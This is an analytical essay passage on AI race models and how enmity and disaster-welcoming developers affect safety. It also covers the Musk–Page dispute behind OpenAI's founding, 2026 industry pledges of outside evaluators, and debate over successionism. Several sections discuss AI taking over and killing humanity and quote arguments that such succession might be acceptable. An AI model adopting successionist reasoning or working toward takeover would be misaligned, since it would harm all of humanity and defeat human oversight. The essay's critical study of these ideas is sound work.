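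The finding about information is less secure than the finding about enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the model more realistic by adding luck, so the team with the best score doesn't always win. They found that states take fewer risks when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. Greater enmity still led states to choose less safety or the same amount, whatever they knew.

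One of their historical examples shows that a false belief can have the same effect as a real threat. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

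### Why a team might not want its rival to win

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that enmity can be high either because states are already rivals or because losing the race may do them real harm. They note that the United States accepted dangers in building the atomic bomb because it feared Nazi Germany, and presumably would have accepted fewer if it had been racing Britain instead.

Armstrong and colleagues were optimistic that people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But some of these measures require more than politeness, and whether politeness helps depends on what causes the enmity.

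Suppose the head of one lab believes that the head of another would use a safe AI to replace humanity. In the model, "safe" means only that the AI does what its makers intended, so she sees little difference between his success and a disaster, and her enmity, e, is close to 1. A frank conversation could lower e if she has misunderstood him, but even a pleasant one will confirm her fears if she has understood him correctly.

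In that case, he would have to change what he plans to do if he wins, or bind himself to do something else. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model to examine one such commitment, a promise by AI firms to share any enormous profits. If the promise is credible, a rival's victory is worth more to the losers, which lowers e even if nobody becomes friendlier. But a share of the profits won't reassure someone who expects the winner to get rid of her. She would need a promise about humanity's survival that she could check.

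### A team that welcomes disaster

Every team in the 2013 model regards disaster as the worst outcome or, at maximum enmity, as tied for worst. Some successionists don't, so the calculations below extend the model to include them. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor the researchers who later built on their model made these calculations.

Suppose one team values a disaster at 1, the same as its own safe win. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, perhaps because it expects the rival's AI to keep humans in charge. If this team wins, it gets 1 whether or not its AI is safe. If a rival with safety level r wins, the team gets 1 − e when the rival's AI is safe and 1 when it causes a disaster, for an average of 1 − er. Winning is therefore better than losing by er.

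Taking fewer precautions increases the team's chance of winning and has no downside for it. As long as its enmity is above zero and its rival takes any precautions, its best choice is to take none (s = 0). If politeness reduced its enmity from 1 to 0.1, the team would care less about winning but would still have no reason to be careful. Even with no enmity (e = 0), it would be indifferent among all levels of safety.

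Lowering enmity can make developers more careful if they mind extinction too little, but not if they don't mind it at all. Suppose every team values disaster at d, somewhere between 0 and 1, where 1 means not minding it at all. Cutting safety by ε now lowers a team's expected payoff by only ε(1 − d)/n, and the equilibrium safety level becomes s = μ(1 − d)/(ne). With two teams, μ = 1, d = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50%, compared with zero when d = 0. Lowering enmity, e, to 0.25 brings the risk back to zero. Critch's egoists, who would let humanity die out for the sake of their own projects, may have a d below 1, in which case good relations could still make them more careful.

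The closest published result comes from a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. Expected safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, when states consider disaster worse on average. A state that minds disaster less also makes its rivals less careful, because they respond to its lower safety by reducing their own.

This response can be severe. Suppose two teams have μ = 1, and one welcomes disaster while the other dreads it and knows what the first is like. If the first team wins, disaster is certain. The second team wins with probability (1 − s)²/2, so it maximizes its chance of winning safely, s(1 − s)²/2, by choosing s = 1/3. It then wins 22% of the time, and a third of those wins are safe, so the overall risk of disaster is about 93%.

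The second team's enmity doesn't appear in that calculation because its rival never wins safely. Courtesy between the teams changes nothing on either side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the underlying point without algebra, warning that those prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first.

Adding a second careful team hardly helps. Even if enmity between the two careful teams drops from its maximum to zero, the risk falls only from about 89% to 88%. Keeping the reckless team out of the race would help far more, because two careful teams with an enmity of 0.5 would run no risk in the same conditions.

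All of this assumes that people who welcome disaster set their lab's level of safety, s. A researcher who privately welcomes disaster doesn't set s, and his employer may never learn what he thinks.

### How suspicion affects the careful teams

Hostile talk could still do harm by persuading careful developers that their rivals welcome disaster. Suppose two teams both dread it and have an enmity of 0.5, but each gives a probability q that the other would take no precautions at all. With μ = 1, balancing the gain from cutting safety against the cost gives

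(1 − s)(1 − 3qs) = 0

If q is at most 1/3, both teams choose s = 1 and there is no catastrophe. If q is higher, they choose s = 1/(3q). For example, if each team thinks there is an even chance that the other welcomes disaster (q = 1/2), both choose s = 2/3. The risk of catastrophe is then 33%, although both teams would have taken every precaution if they had not misjudged each other.

A vague rumour that leaves q at 0.1 does no damage here, which gives some support to the view that a few harsh words don't matter. A campaign that convinced half the industry that the other half wanted humanity dead would do damage. But if the accusation is true, people should make it, because a team that kept s = 1 against a rival with no precautions would never win, and disaster would be certain instead of very likely.

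Respect is therefore most useful where enmity comes from mistrust, because people who talk honestly can discover that they were mistaken. It is much less useful where both sides understand each other and want incompatible things. Describing successionists' beliefs without exaggeration can still protect everyone else from a needless race, even if it has no effect on the successionists.

### When developers can respond to each other

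In the 2013 model, each team makes one choice and then waits for the result. Teams don't communicate, sign agreements, face a regulator or change their goals. Armstrong and colleagues suggested adding different levels of enmity between different pairs of teams, or letting the race unfold over time. Later researchers have added some of what the model leaves out. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, models a race with many steps and examines when developers will skip safety procedures and when doing so would cause enough harm to matter for regulation.

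*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is about agreement. It is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, two countries either pause or race, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country values its rival's safe win at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W plays the same role as e but covers the military consequences of losing as well as hostility.

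They also let catastrophe be much worse than losing, giving it a value of −C. For two evenly matched countries at the lower uncertainty level they examine, a mutual pause is stable under their formula if C is at least 1.6 when W = 1, but C needs to be only about 0.8 when W = 0.7. Less hostile countries can therefore keep to a pause even if they fear catastrophe less.

But a stable outcome isn't certain to occur, because at W = 1 a mutual race is also stable until C reaches about 8.9. Across that wide range, the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other, as in the two-developer example. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion by assuming that states put survival first. They call the competition a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would betray the other even if it expected cooperation.

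Other work supports the idea that fear of losing makes people rush. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes everything and the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive, although a catastrophe would hurt winner and loser alike. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people in a simplified race chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game like this can't show how the head of an AI company would behave, but the result fits the version of the 2013 model in which teams that know they are weak take more risks.

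*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, also finds that the danger comes from laggards. It models states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. In the model, when the competitors are only moderately adversarial, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. This agrees with most of the 2013 results from Armstrong and colleagues. They found an exception when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

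*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to the 2013 results. It models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the leader holds back so that safety research can keep up, unless the leader is already too far ahead. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

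Stronger rivalry can make pacing easier in this model. In the version where the risk is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research, pacing becomes possible when the risk reaches (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research, α is how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how quickly its rival's progress lowers them. If g = 0.5 and α = 2, increasing β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the required risk from 0.5 to 0.25. When each firm's progress mostly cancels out the other's gains, the firms earn little by both racing, so they give up little by slowing down together.

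This doesn't quite contradict the older finding, because β measures lost business rather than hatred, and the firms can respond to each other, unlike the teams in the 2013 model. Racing stops being an equilibrium at (1 − g)α, which doesn't depend on β. Firms that could pace may still race if each expects the other to race, so rivalry can make cooperation more worthwhile without making the firms trust each other enough to begin.

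Secrecy made the 2013 race safer, but it makes restraint harder when restraint depends on watching a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, one firm can build a larger lead before the other reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a related model in which firms can stop permanently. When the risk is high, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they can't observe each other properly, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. This is a reason to worry about hostility that leads labs to publish less, as Critch thought the criticism of OpenAI might.

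Greater danger encourages cooperation in several of these models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding a growing risk of catastrophe to a race could create conditions for cooperation. But the danger restrains only people who want to avoid it. A firm whose owners would welcome the disaster would behave as if the risk were zero, and firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race when the risk is zero. Fear would not restrain such a firm, so its competitors would need to offer it something else it wanted or have a government stop it.

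## Did a quarrel over replacing humanity start an AI race?

In the race models, a developer has more reason to rush if it dreads what a rival would do with a powerful AI. Elon Musk says something like this happened to him. In April 2026, he told a jury in Oakland, California, that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, accusing it of betraying its mission as a nonprofit (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). If Musk is right, an argument about whether machines should replace people led to the creation of the company behind ChatGPT and, indirectly, two of its main rivals.

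### The argument by the pool

The fullest eyewitness account is in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which dates the argument to July 18, 2015, at a party Musk and his wife threw in Napa Valley. Page argued that if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome was almost certain to be good. He also thought life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. He worried mainly that paranoia about AI would delay all this, or that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

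New York Times reporters later spoke to two of the guests. In their account, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Page said that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. More than 30 people were at the party, and many who were listening took the argument for one more esoteric Silicon Valley debate.

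Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), gives a different account in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. He places the argument at a Napa Valley birthday party in 2013, where Page asks why a machine's consciousness would be worth less than a person's and Musk answers that he is pro-human.

Musk gave the harshest version in court. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived.

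That answer would make Page an advocate of a pro-extinction view. Tegmark's account doesn't go that far. In it, Page is sure that things will turn out well, which may only mean that he was wrong about the danger. Tegmark wrote within two years of the party. Musk had pledged to fund a research program at Tegmark's institute, but Tegmark liked Page and took care to explain Page's reasons. Musk was speaking almost eleven years after the party, as a plaintiff. None of these accounts comes from Page himself.

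Page had also praised Musk's plan to settle Mars. Fortune (2023) quotes him at a TED event in 2014 calling the wish "to back up humanity" a worthy goal, and he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Such praise would be odd if he didn't care whether humans survived. It is fairly safe to conclude that Page welcomed digital successors and called Musk a speciesist for resisting them, but much less certain that he would have accepted everyone's death.

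### What Musk had already agreed to

The date matters because Musk and Sam Altman, then the head of Y Combinator, were discussing a new lab by the spring of 2015. Their messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of correspondence released in the lawsuit and by OpenAI. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had founded DeepMind, the other lab in this story, in London in 2010 to build AI that could do anything a brain can.

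| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Page and Musk quarrel, in one version | Isaacson |
| End of 2013 | Musk tries to stop Google from buying DeepMind | Isaacson |
| January 2014 | Google announces the purchase | Isaacson |
| May 25, 2015 | Altman suggests a new AI lab to Musk | *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* |
| June 24, 2015 | Musk replies "Agree on all" to Altman's outline | *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* |
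| July 18, 2015 | Page and Musk quarrel, in the other version | Tegmark |
| August 14, 2015 | DeepMind's ethics board meets at Musk's company SpaceX | Metz and colleagues |
| December 11, 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI | *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* |

Both versions have a birthday party in Napa Valley and the same insult, which suggests one event and one wrong date. Tegmark was there and gives the exact day, so 2015 is the better guess. There may still have been two quarrels. Musk often stayed at Page's house and, according to Isaacson, brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively in their late-night talks, so Page could easily have used the insult more than once.

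In that case the insult can't have given anyone the idea for OpenAI. It came nearly eight weeks after Altman's first email and 24 days after Musk accepted an outline that covered the lab's mission, its first seven to ten staff and a five-person governing board. It also came a year and a half after Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, when he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

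The insult could still have hardened Musk's resolve. Agreeing to an outline by email was only a small commitment, and he later called the insult "the last straw". A few weeks after the party he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and Metz and colleagues trace the founding of OpenAI to that dinner. In November Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Yet nobody mentions Page or the quarrel in the compiled emails from May 2015 to August 2017. Some passages are redacted, and the two men also talked in person, but the omission is surprising if the quarrel was the reason the lab existed.

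If the quarrel happened earlier, in 2013, it would precede all the other events, but the story would be weaker because the friendship survived. Page was still praising Musk in 2014, and he gave Musk a seat on the DeepMind board, which Isaacson calls a safety council.

It is also unclear whether the insult ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the 2015 party. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best AI scientists, to OpenAI. Fortune also treats the recruitment as the real break. If so, Page's anger was a result of OpenAI's creation, not a cause of it.

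### Fear of Google

In his first email, Altman gave a reason for the lab that had nothing to do with Page's philosophy. He thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, run as a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world.

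Musk gave the same reason in his testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports him saying that Google at the time had all the money, computers and talent for AI. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reports him saying that Page was "not sufficiently caring" about AI and that there had to be a counterpoint to Google. These two fears are hard to separate, because a man who thinks little of human survival is frightening mainly if he controls the leading lab, and his control makes the lab's monopoly more frightening.

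Musk's attitude to Hassabis is the best evidence that concentrated power worried him at least as much as Page's opinion of humanity. As far as Musk knew, Hassabis was not a successionist. In 2012 Hassabis had warned him that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there too, and Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on it. But in February 2016 Musk wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that Brockman and Sutskever described Musk as concerned that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". So Musk was afraid of whoever was winning at Google, including someone who shared his fear of extinction.

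Companies were also competing hard before either date for the quarrel. In 2012 the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students put themselves up for auction, and Google won at $44 million, bidding against Baidu and Microsoft. By the end of that year Google and Facebook both wanted DeepMind, which Google later bought for $650 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but he agreed to sell because he didn't think he could compete for researchers otherwise.

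OpenAI joined the same contest. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk believed that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

Recruitment even affected a decision about safety. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever accepted that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building powerful AI, but thought sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". This is a small example of competition shaping a choice about risk without requiring any personal hostility.

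Ambition and money are harder to weigh because the evidence comes from a lawsuit. Musk's case depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity, so it helped him to say he had founded it to defend humanity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had the opposite interest. He told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle, and that Musk didn't prioritize safety and had called the employees who worked on it "jackasses".

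The documents don't fully support either side. Musk testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, but in the emails Altman suggests the lab and Musk answers that it is "probably worth a conversation". In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Musk proposed that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. But he feared AI well before he had an AI company to protect. He raised his fears with President Obama in May 2015 and gave the nonprofit about $38 million, though Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes that this was far less than the $1 billion he had pledged.

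A jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original structure, so the verdict doesn't settle why the founders started the lab.

### From one new lab to three

The quarrel's largest possible effect is through what OpenAI became and who left it. In 2017 the founders realized that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money for the computers they needed. Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control. According to notes his associate Shivon Zilis sent him that August, Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They now had the same fear about Musk that he had about Hassabis. Later that year Musk tried to take over the lab and join it to Tesla, his car company. When the others resisted,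 he left.

OpenAI then needed new money, formed a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei and other researchers thought this made OpenAI too commercial. They tried and failed to get the board to remove Altman, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023. Isaacson writes that Musk resented being left out of a company he had founded and funded. Musk also worried that Microsoft's and Google's chatbots would spread political bias, and that AI might turn against humans.

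None of these splits was about whether AI should replace humanity, though there was plenty of personal hostility, especially in the founding of xAI. The people involved all said that AI was dangerous and that somebody more responsible should build it. Altman told the New York Times that "the closer people are to being pointed in the same direction", the more contentious their disagreements become. People who agree about protecting humanity can therefore split into rival labs without any successionist to provoke them, which is uncomfortable for someone who worries about races.

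The new labs probably did make the competition faster. Google hurried out its own chatbot after ChatGPT appeared. Musk told the editor of The Economist that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow (reported in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). In most versions of the 2013 race model, having more teams also increases the risk.

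### If Page had been kinder

In this case Page, the successionist, insulted Musk, who was defending humanity, and nobody at the party seems to have been rude to Page. The case therefore can't show what happens when campaigners are rude to people like him. By Tegmark's account, Musk asked Page to explain himself, which is roughly what an advocate of respectful engagement would recommend, and he had been doing so as a friend for years.

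If Page had left out the word but said everything else, Musk would still have heard the head of the company that owned DeepMind say that digital life was the desirable next step and that trying to stop it was a mistake. Musk had already tried to block DeepMind's sale and accepted Altman's outline. He might have been less angry, and perhaps would have promised less money or worked less hard to recruit Sutskever. That could have mattered to a lab whose best asset was its people. But Altman had his own reasons for wanting a competitor to Google, and Musk's main reason for supporting one would have remained.

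Musk knew Page's views unusually well because they were friends, and the better he understood them, the less he wanted Page in charge. A longer conversation would have helped only if Musk had misunderstood Page. In that case, Page could have explained what he would do if digital minds looked likely to treat humans badly.

A credible commitment to oversight might have reassured Musk more than good manners. DeepMind's founders sold to Google on condition that an independent board would oversee its most powerful AI. Musk sat on the board, which met once, and he decided it was worthless. Unlike an apology from Page, a board with the power to halt a project would have given Musk a reason to think that humans were safe even if Page won. That might still not have been enough, since Metz and colleagues list Musk's anger at losing his stake in DeepMind alongside his alarm at Page's views.

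### September 2026

The leaders of these companies had been feuding for years when Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that companies must slow down. Altman agreed the same day. Musk, whose lawsuit against Altman had failed four months earlier, wrote, "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Hassabis, by then the head of Google DeepMind, also said the essay pointed toward the right path.

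The company leaders committed to less than the headlines suggested. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* describes Anthropic's promise to bring in outside evaluators, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and about the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis said that details still needed working out and connected the plan to his company's proposal for an industry standards body. Musk's three-word statement did not include any commitment from xAI.

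| Leader | Company | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company |
| Altman | OpenAI | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Support for the direction, with details to be settled |
| Musk | xAI | Agreement only |

None of these promises limits how fast the companies develop AI. Amodei said that steps beyond Anthropic's own would need coordination across the industry, so the slowdown still depended on an agreement that nobody had made. Altman also said that day that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. That decision has a cost, but it doesn't slow the training of any model. Two days after the essay, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. In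 early October the pledges were less than four weeks old, so nobody could yet know whether the evaluators would find problems or how the companies would respond.

Even so, the episode shows that leaders who dislike and distrust each other can take the same side on safety. They might still have done it sooner, or promised more, if they had got on better. Musk also had a business reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic was renting a lot of data-center capacity from him. The comparison with 2015 is loose. Amodei and Altman were not asking each other to accept the end of humanity, and both said they were worried about the same danger, while Musk and Page disagreed about whether it was a danger at all.

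That difference may explain more than tone does. In several of the race models, a greater risk makes rivals more willing to hold back, provided both want to avoid the disaster. Amodei's appeal rested on a risk he thought had just increased, and he made it to people who had said for years that they feared it. Anyone making a similar appeal to Page in 2015 would first have had to persuade him that fear of digital minds was more than paranoia.

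Outside evaluators also suit people who don't trust each other. If someone independent can check Anthropic's safety practices, Altman doesn't have to believe Amodei's account of them, and he can open OpenAI to the same checks without repairing the relationship. DeepMind's board could have provided such a check for Musk, but it met only once, and he left that meeting convinced that he needed his own lab.

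## Must the case for extinction be stronger before it is tolerated?

When Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, he was arguing with him as well as insulting him. Philosophers first used the word against people who discount the suffering of animals, and they had a point. If a being's species doesn't matter in itself, someone has to explain why the loss of our species would outweigh the arrival of a better one. People who demand a far stronger case for extinction before they will tolerate the view should be able to say what is wrong with the existing case, and should also say what they mean by tolerating it.

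### What would be bad about extinction

Torres distinguishes going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early, but people disagree about whether the condition itself would be bad.

On what Torres calls an equivalence view, the condition of being extinct doesn't matter. A disaster that killed everyone would be the worst possible disaster because it would kill the most people, but nobody would be left to miss humanity. If people freely stopped having children and the last generation lived well, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications, and still thinks we have very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone.

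On a further-loss view, humanity's absence is bad in itself, because it would rule out all future happiness, art and discovery. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing all of them was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime.

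People with pro-extinction views think humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence, but most of them still condemn killing. Benatar, for example, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and he accepts only the second.

Successionism complicates all three views because AIs would be left behind. The table applies Torres's categories to three possible outcomes.

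| Outcome | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses to have no children, and no AI follows | Not bad | Very bad, because the whole future is lost | An improvement |
| AI kills everyone and has no experiences of its own | Very bad, because of the deaths | Worse still, because the future is lost too | The deaths are very bad, the emptiness afterward an improvement |
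| AI kills everyone and then flourishes | Very bad, because of the deaths | The deaths are very bad, but the loss afterward may be small | The deaths are very bad, and the rest depends on how much the AIs suffer |

The killing is wrong on all three views, so successionists need either a peaceful route to replacement or a reason to think that something outweighs the deaths. The further-loss view, which people usually cite as the reason to prevent extinction, is the most compatible with their position, because they can say that AIs will provide the valuable future that matters on this view.

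### Whether impartial people should prefer humans

Matthew Barnett makes this argument to utilitarians, who think we should produce as much well-being as possible no matter who enjoys it. Many of them want to delay AI because even a small cut in the risk of extinction protects an enormous future. Barnett agrees this reasoning works for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind. But an AI that took over would leave a civilization, which might spread across the galaxy and contain more well-being than ours ever would. Anyone who still calls this the loss of nearly all value must be assuming that the AIs' lives count for less, which Barnett suspects is speciesist.

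He adds that everyone alive today will die anyway, and that people who don't yet exist, with values we might find strange, will run the world. He doesn't see why it would be obviously much worse if AIs ran it instead. He still regards everyone's death as a tragedy, but he counts it as a loss to the people who die, so he compares it with the other ways those people might die.

His comparison begins with a 2% risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which he treats as killing everyone, and a ten-year pause that would cut the risk to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause. If advanced AI could have saved them all, the pause would cause 680 million deaths, equal to 8.3% of the world's population. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save about 82 million lives on average, so the pause would cause roughly eight times as many deaths as it prevents.

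Different assumptions reverse the result. On Barnett's figures, a ten-year pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by 8.3 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects a pause to halve it should therefore support the pause, even if he cares only about people alive today. If AI-driven medicine could prevent only half the deaths, the break-even point falls to about 4 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should then support a pause if he expects it to halve the risk.

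The weak point in the larger argument is its estimate of what AIs would be worth. Impartiality requires us to count their well-being if they have any, but it gives us no reason to think they will have any or will want to create more of it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the moral premise, but on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* they argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious. Even if it were, they wouldn't expect it to fill the universe with flourishing minds, because that is only one of many things it could want.

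Soares illustrates the worry with a parable. An engineer who values complexity takes comfort in the thought that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then kills everyone, dismantles other stars and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which no two speeches are the same. The shows are complex, but nobody enjoys them, not even the AI, which never had feelings.

Barnett replies that, for all we know, an AI civilization might be worth far less than ours or far more, so he thinks we should suspend judgment rather than assume the worst. He also points out that developers will shape AIs with human data and training, so we shouldn't think of them as minds picked at random.

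Yudkowsky and Soares argue for expecting the worse outcome without assuming that humans are special. They think most possible minds would not value other kinds of minds. If such a mind gained control first, it would use up the resources that every other civilization needed. They call this "something like a cosmic paradox of tolerance", in which people who want a diverse and surprising future can't hand it to a mind that would make everything the same.

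The main dispute is therefore over how far training narrows the range of possible minds, and no evidence yet settles it. Barnett has shown that people who claim to be impartial can't just assume a future without humans is worthless, but not that it would be anywhere near as good as a future with humans.

Others reject the demand for impartiality. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. If a human agreed with them, Williams thought, the only question left would be whose side he was on. Parents favor their own children without claiming that the children are objectively superior, and on this account humans may favor humanity in the same way. Barnett responds by replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how the argument sounds. That is a fair warning about where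 group loyalty can lead, but it doesn't count against a person who only wants his group to survive, since North Americans may object to a plan to replace them.

Barnett doubts that ordinary people feel much loyalty to the species. He asks us to choose between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years before dying in pain, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right. But the first future gives them a century of happiness, which an AI takeover wouldn't guarantee.

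### Whether AIs are our descendants

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Hans Moravec explaining that he was less alarmed than others by the prospect of AI taking our place because he saw future machines as "ourselves in more potent form". If he is right, humanity continues after they take over, much as a family continues after the grandparents die.

Richard Sutton developed the idea in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring, whose achievements we should celebrate, or as outsiders who should horrify us. He also gives a reason for pride. Plants, animals and people reproduce without understanding how, so parents can make an intelligent child but can't explain its intelligence, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it. Sutton considers the arrival of designed minds one of the four great stages of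 the universe, after stars, planets and life.

Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable. Nobody governs the whole world or can get it to agree on how to run things. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, and they won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concludes that either AIs or people augmented by AI will succeed us.

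Patel accepted every step of this and still wasn't reassured. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Kinship alone is therefore no reason to trust our descendants. Patel thought people should treat AIs as sensible parents treat children, not planning their whole lives but trying to raise them to be honest and refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone shares. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

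Sutton then conceded that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with a remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, in which he imagines AIs taking over and killing us all and asks whether that would be so bad. He may only have wanted his listeners to question their own importance. But anyone who believes succession must be voluntary has to oppose a takeover that kills everyone, even if they also think it arrogant to expect our species to last forever.

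Kulveit uses the family comparison to argue against successionists. Most people want their own children to inherit the future, and successionists will have to use force or trickery to overrule them. Children normally take over from parents who chose to raise them, and they don't cause their parents' deaths.

Sutton's reason for pride doesn't fit existing AI very well either. Developers train today's systems on vast amounts of data and can't fully explain how they work, so in that respect the systems are more like children than he suggests. The pride would make sense if researchers first reached the understanding he predicts.

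Sutton's inevitability argument is also weaker than it seems. Countries have agreed to ban chemical weapons without a world government, so the lack of one doesn't rule out limits on AI. Even if some form of succession is certain in the long run, people can still affect when it happens and what sort of AI takes over. Sutton himself says that the outcome could be good or bad. Kulveit warns that followers of every genocidal ideology have claimed to know where history is going. That comparison is unfair to a scientist who gives reasons for his forecast, but it is a more useful warning for listeners who might stop asking whether an outcome is good once they are told it is coming.

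### Whether greater minds have greater worth

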